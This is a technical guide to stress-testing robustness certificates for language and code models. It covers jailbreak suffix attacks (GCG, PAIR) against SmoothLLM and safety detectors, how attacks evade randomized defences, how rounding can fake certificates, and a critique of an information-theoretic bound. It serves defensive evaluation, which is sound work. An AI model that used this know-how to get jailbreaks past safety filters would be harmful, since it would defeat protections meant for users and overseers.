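If doubling the number of steps breaks more tasks, the original run was too short. In the attack by Chen and colleagues, going from 100 to 500 steps raised the success rate from 88% to 99.3%. The tester should keep doubling until the number of broken tasks stops growing, then do the same with restarts. If several tasks each broke in only one of 20 restarts, more restarts will probably break other tasks.

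Pintor and colleagues suggest a test that needs no second run. They track the lowest loss so far and flag the attack as unfinished if the last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total decrease. For example, if the lowest loss fell from 3.30 to 1.80 over the whole run and from 1.85 to 1.80 in the last ten steps, those steps account for 0.05/1.50, or 3.3%, of the decrease, and the attack should continue.

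They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used Python attack libraries. The code returned the last point of the search even when an earlier point had succeeded. For k-Winners-Take-All, this hid successful attacks on 23% of the images. Those libraries may have changed since 2021, but anyone using borrowed attack code should check which point it returns.

### Does the attack beat random search?

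If a gradient step takes about as much compute as three forward passes, an attack with five restarts of 200 steps each takes about as much as 3,000 forward passes, so random search should get 3,000 tries at the same radius. If random search does better than the gradient attack, the likely explanation is gradient masking or a bug, and the tester should go back to the gradient checks. Beating random noise is easy in 81,920 dimensions, so a gradient-free method that uses the results of its earlier tries is a better comparison.

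PGD and random search should be compared task by task. If PGD breaks 30 tasks and random search breaks 10, but six of those 10 are tasks that PGD missed, then PGD is failing to find attacks that exist, even though its total is higher.

When a gradient-based attack on text loses to a gradient-free one, the reason may simply be that the gradient is a poor guide to which edits will help. Chen and colleagues' token-swapping attack had a success rate of 88% when it chose swaps without the gradient, but 43% when it used the gradient. The gradient was probably a poor guide there because a token swap is a large change and their system included a filter. The three runs with gradients had success rates of 42%, 82% and 4%, so a tester who ran only one of them could have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one it was. That is a good reason to report results from several random seeds.

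### Does it break the undefended model?

If the certificate depends on a protective component, the tester should remove that component and repeat the attack. For a Gaussian certificate, this means setting the noise to zero. If the attack can't break the unprotected model at the same radius, its failure on the protected one is very little evidence of robustness, as with the fixed text and GPT-5 Mini.

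Sometimes the certified radius is so small that even the bare model withstands the attack. The tester then has to increase the radius until the bare model starts to fail, and test the protected system at that radius too. If the attack succeeds against the protected system there, it works on this kind of system.

### Does the attack average over the randomness?

If a system adds fresh noise to each prompt, the gradient for one noisy copy may point almost anywhere. Averaging over $n$ copies reduces the random part by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If the random part of one gradient is five times as long as the useful part, averaging over 100 copies makes it half as long as the useful part. Pintor and colleagues averaged over 200 noisy points in the repaired attack on random input transformations, and the share of correctly classified images fell from 32% to zero. Two standard attacks without averaging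 left 12% of images correctly classified.

The tester can check whether noise is making the attack fail by fixing the noise at one value and attacking the resulting deterministic system. If the attack succeeds there but fails when the noise varies, it needs to average over more noise samples. If it fails in both cases, something other than the noise is the cause.

Averaging can take too much computation, and random changes to tokens are especially difficult. Chen and colleagues reduced the robustness of most of the deterministic defences they tested to nearly 0%, but three randomised ones, including SmoothLLM, still refused between 62% and 88% of the attacked prompts. They doubt that these defences are so robust, because a suffix of 20 tokens is long enough to change what a request means. They recommend using a certificate as well as an attack in such cases. That doesn't help someone testing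 the certificate itself, who can use planted failures instead.

### Can the attack find planted failures?

In a planted-failure test, the tester builds a system that is known to violate the claim and runs the attack on it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, devised a version for image classifiers. For each image:

1. Keep every layer of the classifier except the last.
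2. Sample many points well inside the allowed radius, and one or a few exactly on its boundary.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner points from the boundary points perfectly. Every boundary point is now a violation.
4. Run the original attack on the modified classifier, along with a random search of about the same cost.

An attack passes if it finds a violation for at least 95% of the images and does much better than random search. Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed. One of the failed evaluations reported that 60% of images remained correctly classified under attack, but its attack found only 4% of the planted failures. Zimmermann and colleagues found that some layers in the code were still in training mode, so the model's behaviour changed during the attack. After they froze those layers and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted failure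 and left at most 1% of images correctly classified on the original model.

Adding inner points to the test makes the failures harder to find, and adding boundary points makes them easier to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If random search then does nearly as well, the test has become too easy to be informative. This happened with one of the two flawed evaluations that passed. The other passed because its attack was sound. The evaluation's mistake was to push images away from the label the model predicted instead of the true label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. An attack on code that moves away from the model's own clean program can have the same problem on tasks that the model fails.

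The method could be adapted to `count_even`, where the deciding token is the digit after `==`. The tester records the model's last-layer activations just before that digit, for many small shifts of the prompt embedding and a few at the full radius. The tester then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups and adds its score to the wrong digit's score. With enough weight on the classifier, the modified model writes the wrong digit at those full-radius shifts and the right one at the small shifts. To find these planted failures, PGD has to compute gradients through all the original layers, as it would for a real failure.

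A Gaussian certificate's theorem holds for any model, including a modified one, so the tester can plant an error in the claimed radius instead. In one artificial example, the program passes whenever the noisy embedding has moved less than 0.049 along a fixed direction. With noise of standard deviation 0.02, the true radius is 0.049, but the tester claims 0.059 and runs the attack. At a shift of 0.055 in that direction, only 38% of noisy copies pass, which violates the claimed certificate. A gradient attack should find this violation easily, and if it doesn't, there is almost certainly a bug.

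#### Failures that strong attacks miss

An attack that passes a planted-failure test may still miss real failures. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) contains planted failures that attacks can't find. It was built to test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a network robust. Verifiers often run a quick attack before attempting a proof, and that attack would catch an obvious failure before the proof was tested.

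Researchers trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and the right answer at every other point that PGD could find near the same inputs. They then discarded any planted failure found by PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, or by AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, which left 206 planted failures. The networks had between 10 and 75 inputs, compared with 81,920 for the embedding of `count_even`. In the two networks they examined more closely, moving each input by less than a thousandth was on average enough to restore the right answer, so the failures occupied very small regions. Real failures may be easier to find, since nobody has trained the model to hide them. Still, PGD can miss a failure after five million steps, even in ten dimensions.

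Three well-known verifiers wrongly "proved" some of these networks robust. Two of them shared a software package that mishandled one type of layer, and its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Zhou and colleagues also included ordinary inputs without planted failures, so that a verifier's developers couldn't assume every claim was false. An annual contest for verifiers has since adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every instance has a counterexample, so developers who read it know the answer in advance. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) says only that some instances have one.

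The same idea works for certificates about code models. Besides testing the attack, the tester can run the certifying software on a system with a known failure. If the software still issues a certificate, the tester has shown that the software is faulty without needing an attack.

### How many tasks?

Suppose an attack fails on all of 20 randomly chosen tasks. The formula used earlier for random edits also works for tasks, and gives a 95% upper limit on the attack's success rate of

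$$1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 13.9\%.$$

An attack that fails on all 20 tested tasks could still work on about one task in seven. More steps or restarts on the same 20 tasks make the attack stronger but don't lower this one-in-seven limit. The tasks must also be a random sample, because the first 20 in the benchmark might be unusually easy.

The limit applies to this attack's success rate, and the share of tasks with a violation may be higher. If the attack finds only half of the violations that exist, up to 28% of tasks could have one. Planting failures and counting how many the attack finds gives a rough estimate of its detection rate, but this needs a reasonable sample too. If the attack finds 19 of 20 planted failures, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate for such failures is only 78%. Real failures may also be harder to find than planted ones.

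A weak attack can make the calculation misleading. In the 80 scenarios Nasr and colleagues used, the fixed injection text never worked on the undefended GPT-5 Mini. The same formula gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the success rate, which is a fair estimate for that one text, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

### What to report

A tester who has run several attacks should count a task as broken if any of them broke it, which is how robust pass@1 combines edits. The report should also include the code, the random seeds and every successful perturbation, so that others can repeat the test.

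| Subject | What the report must state |
|---|---|
| Claim | The certified property, the allowed changes, the norm and radius, and the confidence level |
| System | The model version, numerical precision, added noise, and any filters or rewriting |
| Tasks | How many, how the tester chose them, and how many the model solves without an attack |
| Attack | The loss, optimiser, step size, steps, restarts, random seeds and total computation |
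| Attacker's knowledge | Whether the attack used the weights, and how the tester adapted it to the system |
| Loss and gradient | How closely the loss follows real failures, and how well gradients match finite differences |
| Radius | Success rates below, at and well above the certified radius, and with no limit |
| Convergence | The number of extra tasks broken after doubling the steps and the restarts |
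| Comparisons | Results for random search at equal cost and for the undefended model |
| Randomness | The number of noisy copies per gradient, and of fresh samples used to confirm each success |
| Planted failures | How the tester built them, how many the attack found, and how many random search found |
| Result | Tasks broken by any attack, out of how many, with a 95% confidence interval |

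## Interpreting a broken or an unbroken certificate

Suppose the Gaussian certificate for `count_even` has a radius of 0.049, and PGD finds a shift of length 0.045 at which fewer than half of fresh noisy generations pass the tests. This can't happen to the certified system if the theorem is correct, its assumptions hold, and the code computed the radius properly. A violation has one of five explanations, and the tester can rule them out in turn, starting with the one that takes the least work to check.

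| Check | Explanation if the violation disappears |
|---|---|
| Measure the change again, in the certificate's own norm or unit | The change was outside the certified set |
| Certify the original prompt again with more samples | The first certificate was one of the errors that its confidence level allows |
| Recompute the radius with independent code and controlled rounding | The code or its arithmetic was wrong |
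| Run the attack on exactly the system that was certified | The deployed system differs from the certified one |

If the violation survives all four checks, one of the theorem's assumptions is probably false.

### Changes outside the certified set

An attack outside the certified set doesn't contradict the certificate, but it can still do damage. The system may also certify the result, because some systems issue a certificate at run time for each input they receive. These systems have no access to the original input, so the certificate covers the region around the attacked input.

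Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, exploited this in image classifiers. Their attack penalises changes that people would notice, such as rough textures and shifts in colour, but doesn't limit the length of the perturbation. It also averages its loss over 400 noisy copies of the image, so that the classifier gives nearly all of them the same wrong label. Randomized smoothing certifies a large radius when the labels agree this closely.

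In one example, a classifier mislabelled the attacked image and certified the wrong label within a radius of 0.24. The certified radius for the original image was 0.13. Both certificates can be true. If the classifier labelled the original image correctly, the two certified regions have different labels and can't overlap, so the attack must have moved the image by at least 0.13 + 0.24 = 0.37.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the attacked images had larger average radii than the natural ones at all four noise levels, for example 0.65 against 0.47 at a standard deviation of 0.5. Ghiasi and colleagues say the same of ImageNet, but their figures support this only at the lowest noise level (0.31 against 0.30). At the two higher levels, the attacked images had radii nearly 40% smaller than the natural ones. The attack tried only ten wrong labels per ImageNet image, so a fuller search might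 have found larger radii.

The same could happen to a code model that detects defects and certifies its answers against renamed identifiers. An attacker who renames more identifiers than the radius covers might get the answer "no defect", along with a valid certificate that two further renamings won't change that answer. So when the input comes from someone untrusted, a large radius is not evidence that the answer is right.

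### Bad luck in sampling

A certificate with 99.9% confidence can be wrong one time in a thousand. This explains fewer violations than one might expect. The radius of 0.049 came from 1,000 noisy programs that all passed. For a shift of 0.045 to bring the pass rate down to one half, the true pass rate at the original embedding would have to be at most

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.045}{0.02}\right) = \Phi(2.25) \approx 0.988,$$

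and a system with that pass rate would produce 1,000 passes in a row only about once in 200,000 attempts. For a violation at 0.0485, the figure is about once in 2,200. Bad luck is therefore plausible only for violations just inside the radius. Certifying the original prompt again with 100,000 fresh samples will usually settle the matter.

The chance of error also grows with the number of prompts. Chen and colleagues certified 50 prompts at 99% confidence each without correcting for this, so the chance that at least one of their confidence limits is wrong could be as high as 50%. A certificate based on a wrong limit may still be true, because the proof assumes the least favourable model and the real one may do better.

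### Errors in code and arithmetic

Some errors are ordinary bugs, like the mishandled layer described in the previous section, which led two verifiers to certify non-robust networks as robust. Others arise because proofs assume exact real numbers, which computers round.

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for violations that come only from rounding. Their simplest target was a linear classifier, which chooses a label by the sign of $w \cdot x + b$. Its certified radius,

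$$R = \frac{|w \cdot x + b|}{\|w\|},$$

is the exact distance to the boundary between the labels, so no attack inside it should ever succeed. They moved each input towards the boundary by the computed radius and then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. With 100 input dimensions, this changed the label for about half of 10,000 random classifiers. The rate was about 5% when they also required the true length of the change, allowing for rounding, to be within the computed radius.

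For neural networks, they first found an altered image that received a different label, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to that image's distance from the original. A correct verifier would never certify this radius, because the altered image is a counterexample. One verifier wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (16%) for a normally trained network. Another, tested on a much smaller network, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078.

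Ordinary PGD would miss most of these violations because they are so close to the radius. In one example, the rounding error in the radius was in the 13th decimal place, which would hardly matter to a programmer. But the errors grow with the number of operations and the size of the numbers. In an extreme example with inputs of about three billion, they reached roughly 1,000. Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is therefore unreliable. Jin and colleagues instead replace each number with an interval guaranteed to contain its exact value, and report the lower end of the resulting interval for the radius. This reduced the attack's success on the random linear classifiers to zero.

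Rounding can also cause violations deep inside the radius. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier whose input is a single number. It subtracts 210/255 (about 0.82), adds it back, and returns class 1 if the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic, the answer is always class 1. On a computer, it was class 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of 0.82, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. The standard calculation gave a certified radius of 1.9 around 0.82, and a simpler, more cautious one gave 1.26. Both radii include 0, which is only 0.82 away, yet the majority vote changes there.

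The Gaussian proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Rounding leaves a trace of the original input in the last digits of each copy, and this classifier's output depends entirely on that trace. Voráček and Hein used the same idea to build an image classifier with a certified radius of 3 on all 1,000 test images, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could fake certificates this way. For the ordinary image classifiers they tested, a corrected procedure gave almost the same certificates as the usual one, so accidental errors of this size seem unlikely.

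As a precaution, someone certifying a code model can add the noise to the embedding in 32 bits and only then round the result to the model's 16-bit format. The rounding removes most of the digits that could carry such a trace.

### A different system in deployment

A certificate covers the whole computation from the input to the certified property. Suppose a team certifies a 16-bit model on bare prompts with greedy decoding, but the deployed assistant uses 4-bit weights, generates programs by sampling, and wraps each prompt in a chat template, the fixed text that marks where a user's message starts and ends. An attack on the assistant then tests a different system from the certified one.

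The tester should try the same attack on the certified system. If the attack fails there, the tester can introduce the three differences one at a time until it works. If the four-bit weights are responsible, the certificate is still valid for the 16-bit model, but it doesn't protect anyone who uses the compressed one. Jin and colleagues cite earlier findings that verifiers designed for floating-point networks don't necessarily work for quantised ones.

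The difference can be as small as the order in which a computer adds numbers. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer adds from left to right, rounding after each step, and to 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that such effects depend on the deployment environment, and that an attacker could exploit them by designing a network that behaves well in the idealised version a verifier analyses but misbehaves in one particular environment. The paper argues that verification should therefore target the deployed model. A tester who can't do that should at least record the hardware, software versions and batch size for both the certification and the attack.

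### A false assumption

Randomized smoothing assumes that each run of the model is independent of earlier runs. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one label for its first million calls and the other label after that. A certificate based on the first 100,000 calls would be worthless. A coding assistant that stores answers or earlier prompts might violate the assumption less obviously.

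The best-documented case is SmoothLLM, whose guarantee assumes $k$-instability, meaning that a jailbreak suffix stops working once at least $k$ of its characters change. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested this assumption on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. They used GCG and PAIR to generate attacks for 500 harmful requests. In PAIR, one language model rewrites a request until another complies. They then measured how often the attacks still worked as they changed more characters.

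The success rate decayed gradually and did not reach zero. For GCG suffixes on Llama 2, with characters replaced at random positions, the fitted curve after $i$ changes was

$$\text{success rate} \approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376\,i} + 0.013.$$

This gives 21% after one change, 4.4% after six and 2.0% after ten. PAIR attacks generally decayed more slowly and levelled off at a higher value, probably because they depend more on the meaning of the request than on its exact characters.

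A smooth average doesn't quite disprove $k$-instability for individual suffixes, since a mixture of suffixes with different values of $k$ would also produce one. But Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest that each suffix depends on a few critical characters. If so, whether six changes disable a suffix depends on which characters they hit, and no fixed $k$ describes the suffix well.

#### The price of a weaker assumption

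The repaired certificate assumes only that an attack still works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. (This $\varepsilon$ is unrelated to the radius.) If $b$ is the probability that a random copy has at least $k$ changed characters in its suffix, then each copy defeats the attack with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,b$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the original guarantee.

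The earlier example had a 40-character suffix in a 120-character prompt, six changes per copy and eleven copies. With $k = 2$, the strict assumption gave each copy a probability $b = 0.65$ of defeating the attack, and the defence a guaranteed success rate of 86%. If the suffix follows the fitted curve, it still works 15% of the time after two changes. In that case, $b$ falls to 0.56 and the guarantee to 65%.

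The repair needs far fewer copies when each copy has more changes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra consider a 240-character prompt with a 100-character suffix, 24 changes per copy, $k = 6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Each copy then defeats the attack at least 93% of the time. They suggest ten copies for a guarantee of 95%, but three are enough by their formula.

The more serious drawback is that the guarantee now depends on a measurement. $\varepsilon$ is defined for a single suffix, but the measured value is an average over many. An average of 4.4% after six changes could mean that every suffix works 4.4% of the time, or that one suffix in 23 always works. A majority vote stops the attack in the first case, but in the second it doesn't stop the suffix that always works.

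The fitted curve also starts at only about 31% with no changes. If this is because most of the suffixes never worked, the ones that did would still work about 14% of the time after six changes, nearly three times the assumed $\varepsilon$. The threat model also excludes attackers who adapt to the random changes. An attacker who optimised a suffix over many randomly altered copies of the prompt might well find one that still works after such changes more often than the assumed $\varepsilon$ allows.

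### Reading the gap after a failed attack

If every attack within the certified radius fails, the tester can compare that radius with the size of the smallest successful attack outside it. For example, if an attack on `count_even` succeeded at 0.06, the certificate of 0.049 would be close to the largest valid one.

A wide gap between the certificate and the best attack found can come from a weak attack, a conservative proof or both. Chen and colleagues show that a better derivation can't enlarge a smoothing certificate that uses only the pass rate at the original prompt, because some model with that pass rate is as fragile as the bound allows. A larger certificate needs more information about the model, such as a limit on how quickly its output can change.

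In their study of worst-case robustness, they attacked a filter for improbable text and three methods that add protective text to the prompt, each on three chat models. The white-box attack reduced the share of refused requests to 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations and to 2% in the other. Robustness can't be lower than zero, so these results leave almost no gap between the upper and lower bounds. When they optimised the same attack on the undefended models and then tried it on the defended ones, the refusal rate was between 70% and 100%. Those results alone would have given a tester an upper bound that was far too high. The scoring only looked for refusal phrases, so 0% means that no answer contained one, and some of the answers may still have been harmless.

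#### Certificates of about two tokens

Attacks on the randomised defences were much less successful, so Chen and colleagues also calculated certificates for safety detectors, which are language models instructed to label a request as safe or unsafe. Before each decision, the system replaces 10% of the tokens at random, and a second model tries to repair the text. Over 50 harmful requests, the average certified radius was 2.02 token substitutions for a detector based on GPT-4o, 1.54 for one based on Llama 3 8B, and 1.02 for one based on Vicuna.

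A few substitutions can make a harmful request harmless, which limits how large these radii can usefully be. For each request, the researchers marked the smallest set of tokens whose removal would eliminate the harmful meaning. The largest useful radius is one less than the size of that set. It averaged 2.12, so the GPT-4o certificate leaves very little room for improvement. Nobody outside the team checked these markings.

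Another experiment used random masking instead of random replacement, GPT-4o to repair the text, and Llama 3 as the detector. The average radius was 2.76, above the supposed ceiling. This is possible because the certificate applies to the detector's label, whereas the ceiling depends on the text's meaning. GPT-4o can restore missing harmful words from the context, so the detector may still label the text "unsafe" after an edit has removed them. Part of the certified radius may therefore consist of false alarms.

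#### What the suffix result measures

For suffix attacks, the average certified radius with Llama 3 was 6.41 tokens. The system leaves the first ten tokens of the request unchanged, adds 20 copies of a padding string at the end, and randomly replaces 25% of the tokens after the first ten. The radius counts substitutions anywhere after those ten tokens, including in the padding. The certificate does not cover insertions or deletions, so it does not guarantee protection against every six-token suffix.

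The radius also depends heavily on the settings. If the system masks each token with probability $\beta$, even a perfect vote guarantees a detection probability of only $\beta^d$ after $d$ substitutions. Chen and colleagues count a request as detected if this probability is at least $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, so $\beta$ sets an upper limit on $d$ that can be calculated without running the detector. The table compares these limits with their masking results.

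| Share of tokens masked | Average certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.87 | 4 |
| 25% | 6.57 | 7 |
| 50% | 12.35 | 14 |
| 100% | unlimited | unlimited |

The averages are all close to the ceilings, so they depend at least as much on the masking rate and the threshold as on the detector. At a masking rate of 100%, the system ignores everything after the first ten tokens, so edits to that part can't change the label, but the detector can't use any information in it either.

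The threshold is calibrated on harmless requests. If none of 100,000 noisy copies of a harmless request triggers the detector, the 99% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$. In a comparison of several detectors with 10% random replacement, raising the threshold to 0.01 cut the average radius from 1.63 tokens to 0.79, and raising it to 0.1 cut it to zero. Because the threshold is so low, a deployed system that checks one noisy copy of each request has a guaranteed detection rate of only about one in 22,000 at the edge of the certified radius. Applying the certificate's rule would require tens of thousands of copies per request.

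The calculations used a million noisy copies of each request and took about two weeks on eight H800 graphics cards. Much of this computation was unnecessary for these averages. When the researchers recalculated the radii as if they had drawn only 100,000 copies, the average stayed at 1.63 tokens. With 10,000 copies, it fell to 1.37.

#### Comparing the two bounds

The attack results and the certificates can't be combined to measure a single gap. With a 20-token suffix appended to the attacked requests, Llama 3 still refused 82% of them when the defence replaced tokens at random. The certified figure of 6.41 instead concerns a detector's label after substitutions. Chen and colleagues call the two kinds of result "not directly comparable". To get a usable upper bound, a tester would have to attack the smoothed detector and look for the smallest number of substitutions that pushes its detection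 probability below the threshold.

Researchers can sometimes find out why a certificate is small even without such an attack. Chen and colleagues lengthened the prompts by repeating each request five times, and used 25% random replacement as the noise. The ceiling based on meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, but the average certificate reached only 6.62. Because the noise sometimes removes all the important tokens, they estimated that no detector could achieve a radius above 7.96 with it. A better detector could therefore add at most about 1.3 tokens, and this method cannot certify the remaining 6.6 tokens below the ceiling. Noise that spares the important tokens might recover some of those 6.6, but proving a tight certificate for it is still an open problem.

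## Worked example: three attacks on an information bound

Tai's preprint of June 2026, *The Security Budget of Code-LLM Prompt Hardening*, is about filters that rewrite a prompt before a code model receives it, for example by deleting comments. Tai argues that hardly changing pass@1 is not enough to make such a filter acceptable, and supports the argument with theorems about how much information prompts and programs share. Tai also tests one of these theorems with a pool of edits, a fixed suffix and PGD. None of the three attacks produced a violation.

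Tai says that these tests are not an adversarial-robustness certificate. A reader could mistake them for one because they closely resemble the tests of such a certificate, so what they measured is worth checking.

### Mutual information and nats

The entropy of a discrete quantity $X$ measures the uncertainty about its value:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x P(x)\ln P(x).$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If a benchmark has four equally likely tasks, the entropy of the task is $\ln 4 = 1.39$ nats.

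Mutual information is the average amount by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y).$$

Suppose someone sees only the generated program and has to guess the task. If each of the four tasks leads to a different program, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 1.39 nats. If two tasks lead to one program and the other two lead to another, 0.69 nats of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.69 nats. If the model writes the same program every time, the mutual information is zero.

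It makes no difference whether the programs work. Four different faulty programs identify the task just as well as four correct ones.

### The inequality and its proof

Let $p$ be a prompt, $c^*$ the benchmark's reference solution and $c$ the program that the model writes. An edit turns $p$ into $\tilde p$, and from that the model writes $\tilde c$. Tai defines a capacity term and a security term,

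$$\text{Cap} = I(c^*; c), \qquad \text{Sec} = I(c; \tilde c),$$

and proves that

$$\text{Cap} + \text{Sec} \le H(c^*) + I(p; \tilde p).$$

The proof bounds each term separately. For the first, $I(c^*;c) = H(c^*) - H(c^* \mid c)$, and the entropy of a discrete quantity is never negative, so Cap is at most $H(c^*)$.

The second uses the data-processing inequality. For any three quantities, the chain rule gives

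$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, the second term on the left is zero, so $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$. The edited program $\tilde c$ depends on $c$ only through $\tilde p$, so $I(c;\tilde c) \le I(c;\tilde p)$. The original program $c$ depends on $\tilde p$ only through $p$, so $I(c;\tilde p) \le I(p;\tilde p)$. Together, these two bounds give $I(c;\tilde c) \le I(p;\tilde p)$, which completes the proof.

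The second bound assumes that whoever chooses the edit has not seen the random draws behind $c$. Tai used greedy decoding, which makes no random draws.

Suppose that the 164 HumanEval tasks are the whole population, the reference solutions all differ, the model writes a different program for each task, and the edit leaves all the prompts and programs distinct. Then all four terms equal $\ln 164 = 5.10$ nats, and both sides of the inequality come to 10.20 nats, whether the model solves every task or none.

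### The three tests

Tai estimated the terms from the model's internal states instead. For each task, the procedure feeds only the generated function body back into the model, takes the last layer's vector for the final token, and compresses it to eight numbers with principal component analysis. A neural estimator called MINE estimates the mutual information from these vectors, and a nearest-neighbour method estimates the entropy of the reference solutions' vectors, $H(z^*)$.

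All three tests used CodeLlama-7B with four-bit weights on HumanEval tasks:

- The pool contains 23 edits: nine verb synonyms, five notes that ask for leniency or speed, five comments about skipping checks, and four sets of new variable names. Tai estimated Sec for each edit over all 164 tasks and kept the highest value.
- The suffix is one hand-written comment, which says that security checks are disabled. Tai appended it to all 164 prompts without optimising it.
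- PGD could move every entry of the token embeddings by up to 0.5 (an ℓ∞ limit). It took 30 steps, with projection to the nearest token, on 20 tasks.

| Estimate, in nats | Pool of 23 edits | Written suffix | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | 1.76 | 1.64 | 3.83 |
| Sec | 16.85 | 4.42 | 3.85 |
| **Left side** | **18.61** | **6.06** | **7.68** |
| Entropy of the solutions, $H(z^*)$ | 13.00 | 14.48 | 21.10 |
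| Prompt information, $I(p;\tilde p)$ | 12.58 | 5.13 | 12.58 |
| **Right side** | **25.58** | **19.61** | **33.68** |
| Left side as a share of the right | 73% | 31% | 23% |

The left side of the inequality is smaller than the right in every column. In the PGD test, the inequality held by a wide margin even though the attack reduced pass@1 from 75% to 15%.

### No attack could have refuted the inequality

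Because the inequality is a theorem, a violation can only mean that an estimate was wrong or an assumption had failed. Some of Tai's other runs did violate it. In one run on 50 tasks, the left side was 1% above the right, and in another, which averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a program, it was 29% above. Tai attributed both violations to the estimator, and that explanation must be largely right. With KSG, a different estimator based on distances between nearest neighbours, the left side was about 10% of the right for these two sets of embeddings.

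Tai also chose the embedding partly by how well it fit the theorem. A preliminary run on 20 tasks tested four program embeddings against the bound $\text{Sec} \le I(p;\tilde p)$ under five kinds of edit. The embeddings violated the bound for one, two, three and four kinds of edit, and Tai adopted the one with violations for only one kind. This is a sensible way to choose an embedding, but it makes agreement between that embedding and the theorem much less surprising.

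The right side has a deeper problem. The proof needs an entropy that can't be negative, and the entropy of discrete programs meets that condition. The eight numbers are continuous, and continuous entropy can be negative, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. It also depends on the units. Dividing all eight coordinates by 2.4 would lower $H(z^*)$ by $8 \ln 2.4 = 7.0$ nats without changing the true mutual information. The pool test had 6.97 nats to spare, so this rescaling alone would have produced a violation.

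The entropy estimates depend little on the solutions. The pool and suffix tests used the same 164 reference solutions and the same model, but gave 13.00 and 14.48 nats, presumably because Tai fitted the compression to different sets of programs. The PGD test used only 20 solutions and gave 21.10 nats.

### A high score for changing nothing

To break the inequality, an attacker would try to make Sec large. Sec is the information that the edited program retains about the original, so the easiest way to maximise it is to leave the prompt unchanged. With greedy decoding, the two programs are then identical.

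The synonym edits come close to this. Each replaces one of the verbs "Check", "Return", "Compute" and "Detect", and leaves a prompt without that verb unchanged. Of these verbs, the docstring of `count_even` contains only "Return", so seven of the nine synonym edits would not change it. In two of the 50-task runs, a synonym edit left the program's embedding exactly the same for 48 tasks in one run and 46 in the other. As these results would suggest, a synonym edit had the highest Sec in the pool.

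Tai calls the pool the harder case for the inequality and says that it doesn't measure attack success. The evidence on attack success is elsewhere in the preprint, where average pass@1 falls from 36% on the original prompts to 33% across five kinds of edit. Tai doesn't report robust pass@1, which could be considerably lower.

A low Sec doesn't show safety either, since PGD lowered it by breaking the programs. An attack could also do harm while keeping Sec at its maximum. For example, if it added the same security flaw to every program, the programs would still differ from one another as they did before.

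### Estimates the data can't support

The second half of the theorem bounds Sec above by $I(p;\tilde p)$. For the synonym edits, the highest estimate of Sec is 16.85 nats and the estimate of $I(p;\tilde p)$ is 12.41, so the estimates violate this bound by 4.4 nats. The violation isn't visible in the total because Cap is 11.24 nats below $H(z^*)$, its bound in the first half, which offsets the excess in Sec and leaves the 6.97 nats of slack.

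Part of the excess could have a legitimate cause, because the theorem uses the whole prompt, while Tai estimated $I(p;\tilde p)$ from eight numbers per prompt. That compression may have discarded information that still affects the program. But most of the excess probably comes from MINE. In Tai's main run, MINE gave synonym figures of 13.70 nats for Sec and 12.41 for the prompts, while KSG gave 3.66 and 3.60 on embeddings from the same run. Tai mentions the discrepancy among the limitations and treats the comparison for each kind of edit only as a diagnostic.

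The MINE figures are also far too large for 164 tasks. With greedy decoding, the task determines every embedding, so mutual information over these tasks cannot exceed $\ln 164 = 5.1$ nats. One of the 50-task sets had an average Sec of 32.81 nats under MINE, although the maximum for 50 tasks is $\ln 50 = 3.9$ nats.

#### How MINE can overshoot

MINE trains a small network $f$ to give high scores to matched pairs, such as a program and its counterpart after the edit, and low scores to pairs that it creates by shuffling. The estimate is

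$$\text{average of } f \text{ over matched pairs} \;-\; \ln\big(\text{average of } e^{f} \text{ over shuffled pairs}\big).$$

Suppose the network gives 15 to every matched pair and 0 to every other pair. If the shuffled sample contains no matched pairs, the second term is $\ln 1 = 0$ and the estimate is 15 nats. But random pairing would produce a matched pair once in 164 draws on average. Including those pairs raises the second term to about $\ln(e^{15}/164) = 9.9$, which corrects the estimate to 5.1 nats.

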